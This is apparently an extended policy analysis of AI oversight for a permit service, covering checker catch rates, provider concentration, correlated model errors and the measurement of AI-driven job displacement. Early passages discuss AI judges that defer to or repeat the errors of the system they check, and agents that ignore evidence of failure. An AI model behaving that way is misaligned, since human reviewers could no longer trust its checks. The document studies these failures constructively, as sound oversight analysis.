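Naito argues that human minutes still matter even if another AI system could read every draft in minutes, because a fallible checker needs checking too, and where a person is accountable, the chain must end with a human reviewer who faces the same limit on time. This is a good argument against relying on an untested checker, but it overstates the human work involved. People can test the checker on a random sample, and a sample of 400 gives about as precise an estimate of its error rate for a million cases as for 10,000, so the human hours need not grow with the volume.

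Once AI decides which cases people review, the board has to watch a quantity other than review load, because review load no longer tracks the harm. Suppose an AI checker reads the year's 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong, and flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Reviewers then check 650 cases instead of 10,000, the review load drops from 0.89 to 0.06, and 40 errors pass without a person seeing them. A worse checker that flags only 30 per cent of the wrong drafts, and the same 5 per cent of the right ones, sends reviewers 550 cases. The review load is then lower, at 0.05, even though 140 errors pass unseen.

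The board should instead measure the catch rate of the whole process, by planting errors in drafts before the AI checker sees them and counting how many remain in the final decisions. The planted errors should include real mistakes that the drafting tool has made, because Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same errors as the system they evaluate, or defer to it. If both models misread the same kind of land certificate, the checker will pass every wrongful refusal that results, however well it does on invented errors. The board also needs the rate of false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

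A flag is useful only if it leads to a correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on a task. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

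Wang and colleagues conclude that independent AI judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures. They estimated this from annotations made by Claude, an AI model, and did not test it. Their sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to measure how often agents catch and correct their mistakes. The study still gives the permit board a reason to count flagged errors and corrected errors separately.

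Reviewers should also receive a random sample of the drafts that the checker passed, since those may contain kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers must still know how to decide a permit to recognise these errors. Reid and colleagues recommend having people make some decisions themselves, which takes the permit service 40 minutes a case.

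## Dependence on a single AI provider

A permit service with enough reviewers will still stop if its AI provider has an outage. Since all twenty offices use one tool, the board may want to cap the share of work any one provider handles. That cap limits how much work stops in an outage, but how long it stops depends on how quickly the offices can switch to something else. If the provider's model gives a wrong answer, a second provider helps only if its model wouldn't have made the same mistake.

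The share of work that runs on one provider and the time needed to replace that provider can rank services differently. Suppose one service runs everything on a single provider but can move to another in one working day. A second service splits its work evenly among four providers and needs 80 working days to move away from any of them. If a provider withdraws for good, the first service loses one day's output. The second loses a quarter of its output for 80 days, or 20 days' output in total, and it has four providers that might withdraw. Judged by share alone, the first service looks four times as dependent as the second.

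### Counting vendors and counting models

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they examine mergers. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Four vendors with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a service's work score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000.

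If the first three vendors all resell the same underlying model, 90 per cent of the work depends on that model and 10 per cent on another. The score for the model layer is 8,100 + 100, or 8,200. If both models run in the same company's data centres, the score for the cloud layer is 10,000. A limit has to specify which layer it applies to, and contracts have to require vendors to disclose which model and cloud service they use.

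The index suits outages better than its origin in competition policy might suggest. Sharing a model leaves average downtime unchanged but makes failures coincide, and the index measures how much. If every provider is down on a fraction p of days, independently of the others, the share of work that stops varies around its average as follows:

Variance = p × (1 − p) × index ÷ 10,000

If p, the chance that a vendor fails on a given day, is 1 per cent and the four vendors fail independently, at least 90 per cent of the work would stop on one day in a million. If three of the vendors share a model and so fail together, that rises to one day in a hundred.

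The concentration thresholds that competition authorities use don't suit a permit service choosing AI providers, because they were designed to assess market power. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A permit service that divided its work equally among five providers would score 2,000, and few services would want to manage more than five.

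### What financial regulators measure

Banks face the permit board's problem on a much larger scale, and their supervisors have gone furthest in trying to measure it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes separate indicators for concentration and for substitutability, meaning how easily a bank could replace a service. It suggests measuring concentration by counting the critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones, and substitutability by estimating the cost and time of switching. It also proposes recording which services are critical and how many systemically important institutions rely on them.

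Supervisors have made much more progress in tracking which AI suppliers firms use than in assessing how easily firms could replace them. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of these authorities ask firms about their outside AI suppliers, and several look at which suppliers firms use most. The Board found little evidence that anyone assesses substitutability in depth.

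It cites some of the most detailed figures available, from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers had implemented 33 per cent of AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most-named model providers received 44 per cent of all mentions by firms, up from 18 per cent. Each mention counts equally, so a bank that runs its fraud detection on a model counts the same as one that uses it to summarise meetings. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material.

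A top-three share is also compatible with a wide range of index values. Three providers with 44 per cent between them could give an index of about 650, if their shares are equal and all other providers are tiny, or over 1,900, if one of the three has nearly all of the 44 per cent.

In June 2026 the Board published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its proposed practice on outside suppliers covers concentration and business continuity. The Board does not intend the practices as an international standard, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

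The European Union supervises important suppliers directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's supervisory authorities identified the critical providers from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. The authorities published the first list, with 19 names, in November 2025, and Banco de España notes that they must update it every year. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says that most are large cloud and platform companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and SAP. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely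 to come under direct supervision too.

Britain made its first designations in July 2026, three years after Parliament created the power. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Regulators can now gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and make rules for the services they sell to financial firms. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. The government may add more companies, but HM Treasury (2024) expects each designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, and a popular model can gain or lose many users in that time.

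Neither regime limits any provider's share. Both try to make providers fail less often and recover faster, which lowers p in the formula. If supervision halved p to 0.5 per cent, the four-vendor service with a shared model would lose 90 per cent of its work on one day in 200 instead of one in 100. Moving the three resellers to independent models would reduce the risk of such a day ten-thousandfold. But supervision works where no independent alternative exists, and it doesn't require a bank to use a worse product.

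A limit on providers would not cover most technology failures. Outside suppliers caused a third of those in the first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). For cyber incidents at euro area banks, the figure is around one in five, according to *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026). But these figures count incidents and don't show how far each one spread. A fault inside one bank usually stays there, while the European Central Bank is worried about a single supplier whose fault reaches many banks at once.

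### A forced switch at a share below 1 per cent

A provider's share of use can be a poor measure of how hard it is to leave that provider, as the American government's order to stop using Anthropic's software shows. Only 0.7 per cent of the entries in the federal inventory named Claude. Some entries may have used it without naming it, but even several times that share would have been far below any plausible cap. The use of other models elsewhere in government helped an office that had built its work around Claude only if that office could switch to one of them.

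An order of this kind also differs from an outage because nobody expects the service to return, so waiting, which is often sensible during a two-hour failure, achieves nothing. Staff have to move the instructions they wrote for the old model to a new one, test it on their own cases and get it approved.

Short outages can have visible effects too. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that many investors did not switch to a rival chatbot, although several were available. The Board considers the paper an early example of a useful method but warns that it is hard to establish cause and effect from such data.

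### Limits on shares of metals and television audiences

Governments have set limits on supply shares before. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets a benchmark that by 2030 no single outside country should supply more than 65 per cent of the Union's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material, such as lithium or the rare earths used in magnets. The benchmark is for the EU and its member states, so a manufacturer does not have to refuse a shipment because the total has passed 65 per cent.

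The Act avoids the reseller problem by applying its benchmark at each relevant stage of processing. If ore came from five countries but was all refined in one, dependence on a single country could look low for mining but would be 100 per cent for refining. The equivalent for AI would be separate limits for vendors, models and cloud services.

The benchmark is loose, guarding against near-total dependence but allowing a great deal short of that. A market in which one country supplies 65 per cent scores at least 4,225 on the concentration index, whatever the others supply. Using a share makes sense for metals because a new mine or refinery takes years to build, and nobody can quickly test how fast Europe could switch suppliers. With AI models, it is often possible to test the speed of a switch in an afternoon.

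American television shows what can happen to a share limit over time. Federal law bars one company's stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of households with a television. In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, decided to count stations on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels as reaching only half the households in their area, because their signals were weaker. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 per cent of households but be counted as reaching 39 per cent.

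The discount was reasonable when the FCC introduced it. Digital broadcasting then removed the UHF stations' disadvantage, and full-power stations finished switching to digital in 2009. But the discount remained, and owners could keep growing under it. The FCC abolished it in 2016 and restored it in 2017 under new leadership, which argued that the discount and the cap should be reconsidered together. In June 2025 the FCC invited new comments on the cap.

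A discount could easily weaken a limit on AI providers without anyone falsifying a figure. For example, a board might count an open-weight model at half its share because customers can download it and run it on their own computers, which makes it harder for the developer to withdraw. That discount would make sense for offices that run the model themselves, but not for those that reach it through a cloud company. Any such discount should expire on a fixed date unless the board votes to renew it.

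### Different companies, same mistakes

A provider's share matters for wrong answers as well as for outages. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, human judgement. As in Kahn's tyranny of small decisions, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both using it can produce worse hires overall than if neither did. When both rely on one ranking, they both overlook a candidate it underrates, while two separate judges would often make different mistakes.

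*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose two permit tools each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of valid applications. If their errors were independent, both would refuse the same applicant in 0.25 per cent of cases. If both actually refuse the same applicant in 2 per cent of cases, the ratio is eight. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

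A cap on each provider's share would help with this only if different companies' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

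| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, once the researchers allowed for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than roughly five in six) agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, agreement was 5 points higher for the more accurate pair, nearly 7 points higher for models from the same company, and nearly 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. A service that replaces one excellent model with two excellent ones from rival companies may therefore gain less variety than its index implies.

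On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Someone counting vendors would count them as two independent suppliers.

The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a regulator also needs to know how often that happens. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 files. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 100 files, and at 60 per cent agreement they make the same mistake on about 60. If they are wrong on exactly the same files, they make the same mistake on 600. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for a board's own applications.

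Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models' ratings of real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent would get none. Some of those left out were presumably unsuited to the job.

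The result changes when firms have vacancies to fill. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the number of people hired no longer depended on how alike the models were. When all firms used one model, applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Using one model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send only a few applications. Firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model, since the best applicants were less likely to be hired. They did best with the latest model from each company, because those models' accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors were more alike than those of a random selection.

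*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is even more reassuring. It derives a limit on the total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow common advice, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture open. But the same people can lose every time even when total welfare stays high. The permit service also differs from a labour market because an applicant refused by one office cannot accept a better offer from another. For permits, the more relevant finding is the risk that one misreading will exclude the same people everywhere.

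### One agent for everyone

Splitting up work can also have drawbacks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served a whole group with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings where users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the computing scenarios, the single agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, and the team of separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. At the clinic, when information about urgent patients arrived in pieces, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded for 93 per cent of these patients and the team for 57 per cent.

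The experiment shows that agents running the same model can still fail to coordinate. It varied the number of agents and kept the model the same within each team, so it is not evidence that one provider is better than four. If a permit service responded to a share cap by giving each office its own agent, and the offices shared a pool of inspectors, the agents might allocate the inspectors badly whether they came from one provider or several.

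The disadvantage could also be partly fixed. With clearer instructions, such as to book an urgent patient before ending the call, the clinic's team of Opus 5 agents improved from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. A service could also keep one agent in charge of the shared calendar and have a second provider's model ready to take over.

### A share cap or a timed drill

The board can test whether the second model is ready with a switching drill. Someone at headquarters disconnects an office's provider without warning and records how long the office takes to return to normal output with another one. The timing should continue until reviewers catch as many planted errors as usual, or offices will switch quickly to a tool that nobody has checked.

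A simple formula compares this with a cap. If a provider handles a share s of the work, an outage lasts T days and switching takes t days, then:

Days of output lost = s × (T or t, whichever is shorter)

Suppose the service can either cap each provider at 40 per cent of its work or leave all its work with one provider and practise switching. In an outage of 20 working days, a capped service that cannot switch loses 0.4 × 20, or 8 days' output. An uncapped service that can switch in two days loses 2 days' output, so practising switching is the better protection unless switching takes more than 8 days. In a half-day outage, the cap is better because the outage ends before the service can switch. The capped service loses a fifth of a day's output, and the uncapped service loses half a day's.

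Drills also reduce output only slightly. If each office holds one a year and its output halves for the day, the service loses about 0.2 per cent of its annual output. Under a cap, the service must maintain several contracts and sets of tests all year, and its staff must know several tools. The Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

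A drill in one office can make the fallback provider look more reliable than it is, because the provider takes on only one new customer that day. In a real failure, all the failed provider's customers switch at once. If a provider with 40 per cent of a market fails and its customers all turn to one with 30 per cent, the second provider's load rises to 70 per cent, or 2.3 times what it was. The permit service should therefore hold some drills for all twenty offices together and pay for reserved capacity. Even joint drills can't reproduce a failure across the whole economy, which only a regulator with authority over many institutions could rehearse. The board must also confirm that the fallback uses a different model and a different cloud service, since a manager could otherwise pass every drill by switching to a reseller of the same model.

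A cap still makes sense if drills show that offices need months to switch providers and practice does not shorten that time, because limiting one provider's share of the work is then the only way to limit the loss. The same applies if half a day without service would be dangerous, as it might be in an emergency control room.

Neither instrument deals with models that make the same mistakes, but the board can use the drill to test for this. It can have both tools process the same few hundred old files with known answers, then count the files that both get wrong. If there are many, the second tool would still be a good replacement during an outage, but the board should not rely on it to check the first tool's decisions.

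## Jobs displaced by AI

The permit service could pass every switching drill and still employ fewer people than before. Suppose it has 200 clerks, and 20 leave each year. It used to replace them all, but after adopting the tool it replaces only eight a year. Three years later it has 164 clerks, although it has not dismissed anyone.

Whether the tool displaced 36 jobs depends on how many clerks the service would have employed without it. If applications rose so much that the service would have needed 220 clerks working by hand, the tool displaced 56 jobs. If the ministry was going to cut the service to 180 posts anyway, the tool displaced 16. The payroll shows only the 164 clerks employed with the tool. The other candidate quantities are hard to define, but each describes something that happened, while displacement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened. Much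 of that difference consists of people who were never hired.

While only some offices have the tool, the board can compare them with the rest. If offices with the tool go from ten clerks to 7.5 on average, and offices without it go from ten to nine, the tool seems to have eliminated 1.5 jobs per office. That estimate may be too high, because managers who already wanted fewer staff may have adopted the tool first and would have made some of the cuts anyway. It may also be too low, because managers still waiting for the tool may have stopped hiring in anticipation, leaving their offices with fewer clerks than they would otherwise have had. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) points out that studies comparing companies with and without AI have both problems.

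### New York's checkbox

A regulator could ask employers directly whether AI contributed to their layoffs. Federal and state Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws require American employers above a certain size to notify the authorities before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York's labour department added a question to its WARN form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers answer by ticking a box and are then asked to name the technology. New York was the first state to ask this, according to Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

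Over roughly the next year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box for AI, *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reported in May 2026. They gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation. On 3 December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice that cited AI, but did not update the number of filers.

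If employers answered truthfully, the zero is evidence that automation rarely contributed to these layoffs. If it had contributed at one in 50 of those companies, the chance of getting no ticks from 160 would be about 4 per cent. But employers had reasons to leave the box empty. The state changed the form without changing the statute, so they could not be sure they had to answer. The form doesn't define automation, and an employer might think the question concerns only layoffs with no other cause. Ticking the box also brings the company no benefit and could bring bad publicity. The chief executive of a human-resources company, quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), saw "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI.

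New York legislators have tried to get better answers. One State Senate bill would write the question into the WARN statute. Another bill, the AI Labor Information Act, passed both houses in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In early September, lawmakers were still pressing the governor to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

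### 208,000 announced layoffs

Employers are much more willing to mention AI when they announce cuts to the public. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI.

Goldman's figure and New York's zero measure different things. Goldman's figure is a count of jobs, based on corporate announcements over three and a half years. New York's is a count of companies, based on forms that 160 companies filed in one state over little more than a year. Companies can also announce layoffs that are too small to require a notice in New York. It would be fairer to take the companies that publicly blamed AI for cuts affecting New York and check what each of them put on the form.

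Companies have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, because investors may see such cuts as a sign of efficiency, whereas cuts attributed to weak sales are bad news. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 951* (2026), cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59 per cent admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Goldman's total therefore probably includes some jobs that would have gone anyway. But it omits jobs lost through hiring freezes or because nobody replaced a leaver, so it could still be lower than true displacement.

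Some of these layoffs may not involve AI doing anyone's work. The committee's analysis describes job cuts at Meta and Oracle that were meant to help pay for AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. Workers laid off for this reason lost their jobs because of AI in one sense, but a limit on how many tasks AI may take over would not have protected them.

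Challenger's monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI would be an erratic trigger for a cap or review. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A drop this large is very unlikely to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace workers. In November AI was again a major reason for cuts, this time among insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Over the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts.

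Goldman also estimates displacement with a model instead of counting announcements. As of June, it put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, while the 208,000 announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month. The two figures cover different periods, but one would expect the model's estimate to be higher if many jobs disappear without a layoff.

A regulator would also have to choose between gross and net job losses. Goldman estimates that construction work connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting those jobs from the announced layoffs would leave no displacement. But if the harm is lost income, the regulator would need to count losses separately, because the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished and a graphic designer who loses her job is unlikely to be hired to wire a data centre.

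### California's version

California will require more detail from employers. Its law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers mass layoffs that AI or other automation causes "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. Employers must state in their notices the number and type of jobs, the functions the technology will take over and the kind of system involved. The state will publish a quarterly summary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026.

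An earlier California draft covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. A business group objected that this was nearly impossible to establish, citing New York's count of zero, and the committee agreed that hardly any layoff has a single cause. The final wording is more realistic, but someone still has to decide whether AI's part in a layoff is substantial, and the employer decides first. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, and these are modest, at most $500 a day for failing to give notice.

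Counting the jobs displaced by AI is at least inexpensive. California's employment department expected an earlier, broader version of the bill to cost it $1.8 million once and at least $400,000 a year (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 951*, 2026).

Before it became law, the bill also lost its most useful provision, a requirement in the July draft that employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The law instead orders a report on AI and hiring by January 2028. California will therefore count layoffs, although the best evidence so far suggests that most of the change is in hiring.

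### Young workers in exposed occupations

That evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, who use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over each job's tasks.

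Exposure ratings alone give the earliest warning, since researchers can produce them before anyone has lost a job. But they describe what AI could do, and an employer may keep people in a highly exposed occupation for years, or hire more of them because each now produces more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which separate those that replace a person's work from those that help a person do it.

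They found no widespread loss of jobs. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Several other studies they cite also found no widespread decline in exposed occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 against 110, if both started at 100). This shortfall is the study's main figure, and it was 15 per cent in July 2025. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay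 has hardly changed.

The 19 per cent is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not a count of displaced jobs. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and five who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups then have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of nearly 10 per cent, although exposed employment fell by only 5 per cent and nobody is out of work. The gap would also widen if the less exposed occupations boomed for some other reason.

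Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against high borrowing costs as the explanation, and it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but it is not yet known how much.

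Goldman's economists studied people who had already lost their jobs and found that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the finding about young people, who may suffer most from jobs that never open, while older people may suffer most from losing the jobs they have. A regulator who tracked only young workers would miss the harm to older ones.

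### Unemployment and labour's share

Unemployment has the advantage that governments already measure it every month and nobody has to establish why a person lost a job. But unemployment can stay low through a great deal of displacement, because people find other work:

Added unemployment = share of workers displaced per year × years each spends looking for work

Goldman expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If this happens evenly over ten years and each displaced worker is out of work for six months, 0.9 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year and unemployment rises by less than half a percentage point. An ordinary change in the economy could hide a rise that small. The unemployment rate also leaves out graduates who stay at university because nobody is hiring, and anyone who has stopped looking for work.

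Job losses from AI may not arrive evenly. Goldman finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, layoff notices and unemployment could stay low for years and then jump during a recession, when AI's effect would be hardest to separate from other causes.

Labour's share of income is the part that employees receive as pay and benefits. It can fall when people lose their jobs, but also when people keep their jobs and lose bargaining power. A fall is therefore weak evidence of displacement, though it is a useful sign of who gains from growth.

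Employees' share of total income can fall without any job losses. If their pay rises by 3 per cent and total income by 5 per cent, a share of 50 per cent drops to about 49 per cent, whether the extra profit came from AI, high prices or a good harvest. Moving people from employment to freelance contracts also lowers the share, because it counts only what employees receive.

| Measure | When it would warn | Main weakness |
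|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Before any job loss | Employers may keep the jobs |
| Payrolls of young workers in exposed jobs | Within months of a slowdown in hiring | Other causes, and losses among older workers |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | On announcement, perhaps only in a recession | Employers choose the reason |
| Unemployment | Once people lose jobs faster than they find them | Slow displacement hardly moves it |
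| Labour's share of income | Every quarter, with no fixed link to job losses | Profits rise for many reasons |

### Ways round a count

An employer can usually stay out of a displacement count without lying. The easiest way is attrition, which is how the permit service cut 36 posts without giving anyone notice.

Employers can also avoid filing by keeping each round of layoffs small. California defines a mass layoff as 50 or more employees at one site within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a large employer dismiss 49 people every 31 days, or 588 in a year, without filing. One of the New York bills described by the National Law Review would close part of this gap by counting cuts over a whole year and including cuts in hours. Its threshold for hours is 25 per cent of total workforce time, so an employer could still cut 24 per cent without reaching it.

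California's June draft would have counted independent contractors with at least six months' service, but the final law covers only employees. An employer can therefore also keep job losses outside the law's coverage by using contractors for work exposed to AI and letting their contracts expire when the AI system is ready.

Work can also move elsewhere before AI takes it over. Suppose the permit service hands its drafting to a supplier in another country, and the supplier uses AI. The service would report its layoffs as outsourcing, and the supplier would have nothing to report because it never employed anyone to do the work. California's rules on relocation wouldn't cover this, since they apply only when an employer moves all or nearly all of a site's operations at least 100 miles.

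### Could a cap be enforced?

Enforcing a cap on jobs displaced by AI would require far more than an accurate count. If a government allowed AI to displace 100,000 jobs a year, it would have to divide that number among employers and then tell an employer that had used up its share to keep workers it had no work for. The employer would reply that it was cutting jobs because sales were falling. To refuse permission, the regulator would have to prove, one company at a time, what the employer would have done without AI. Some companies that really were in trouble would have to wait for a decision.

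Even a cap perfectly enforced on existing employers would not cover new ones. Suppose a firm with 100 clerks obeys the cap and keeps them all. A new rival with 20 employees and an AI system then undercuts it and takes its customers, and the old firm closes. A net 80 jobs are lost, but the rival replaced none of its own workers, and the old firm closed for lack of business. In the leakage formula, the losses prevented at the first firm are fully offset by those the second causes.

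A cap on displacement across an economy is therefore unworkable. Within one institution, though, a board can enforce a minimum number of staff because it only has to count people. The permit board could insist on keeping 150 clerks who can decide an application unaided. That would protect those 150 jobs and the service's ability to work without the tool, but it would not help the clerks already gone or the service's former outside suppliers.

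### Triggers that need no cause

Labour figures are more useful for deciding when to help people or hold a review. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks instead of the current standard of up to 26, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The extension would not require anyone to show that AI was responsible for the unemployment.

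The trigger is high, though, so it suits a sudden crash, whatever the cause. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 per cent and each displaced person is out of work for six months. Unemployment would then reach 8.5 per cent only if all of the one in 11 workers in Goldman's estimate lost their jobs within a single year. If the same losses were spread over ten years, it would stay well below that level.

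The bill also contains retraining support, called Transition Wages, for workers displaced by AI (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). This support depends on the cause of the job loss, which would reverse the incentive behind New York's empty boxes. Workers would want their employers to name AI, and employers could agree as a favour to departing staff. The number of job losses attributed to AI could then rise sharply with no change in displacement. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason", which avoids disputes over the cause and the unfairness of treating two redundant clerks differently. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require policies beyond unemployment insurance.

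Other federal bills would only collect information. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make companies and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

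A federal form that asks employers to name AI as the cause would probably have the same problem as New York's. Employers can more easily report, and inspectors can more easily check, how many people left each occupation, how many the employer hired and which posts it left empty. Researchers could then compare occupations exposed to AI with others, as the ADP study does, without relying on anyone's explanation of why jobs were lost.

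The employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI is the best early candidate for a review trigger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure, and one employer can do little to move a figure based on millions of workers. Uncertainty about what causes the gap is a serious objection to a cap, but a much weaker objection to a review, which can investigate the cause.

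The rule would have to fix the method in advance. Earlier versions of the study led with a shortfall of 13 per cent for July 2025, using a method that accounted for shocks to individual firms, but the simpler method now gives 15 per cent for the same month. The choice of method would therefore have determined whether a 14 per cent trigger was met. The rule would also need a data source that a private company could not withdraw. California may be building one, since Newsom ordered a dashboard in May 2026 that uses the state's unemployment insurance data to track AI's effects on employment.

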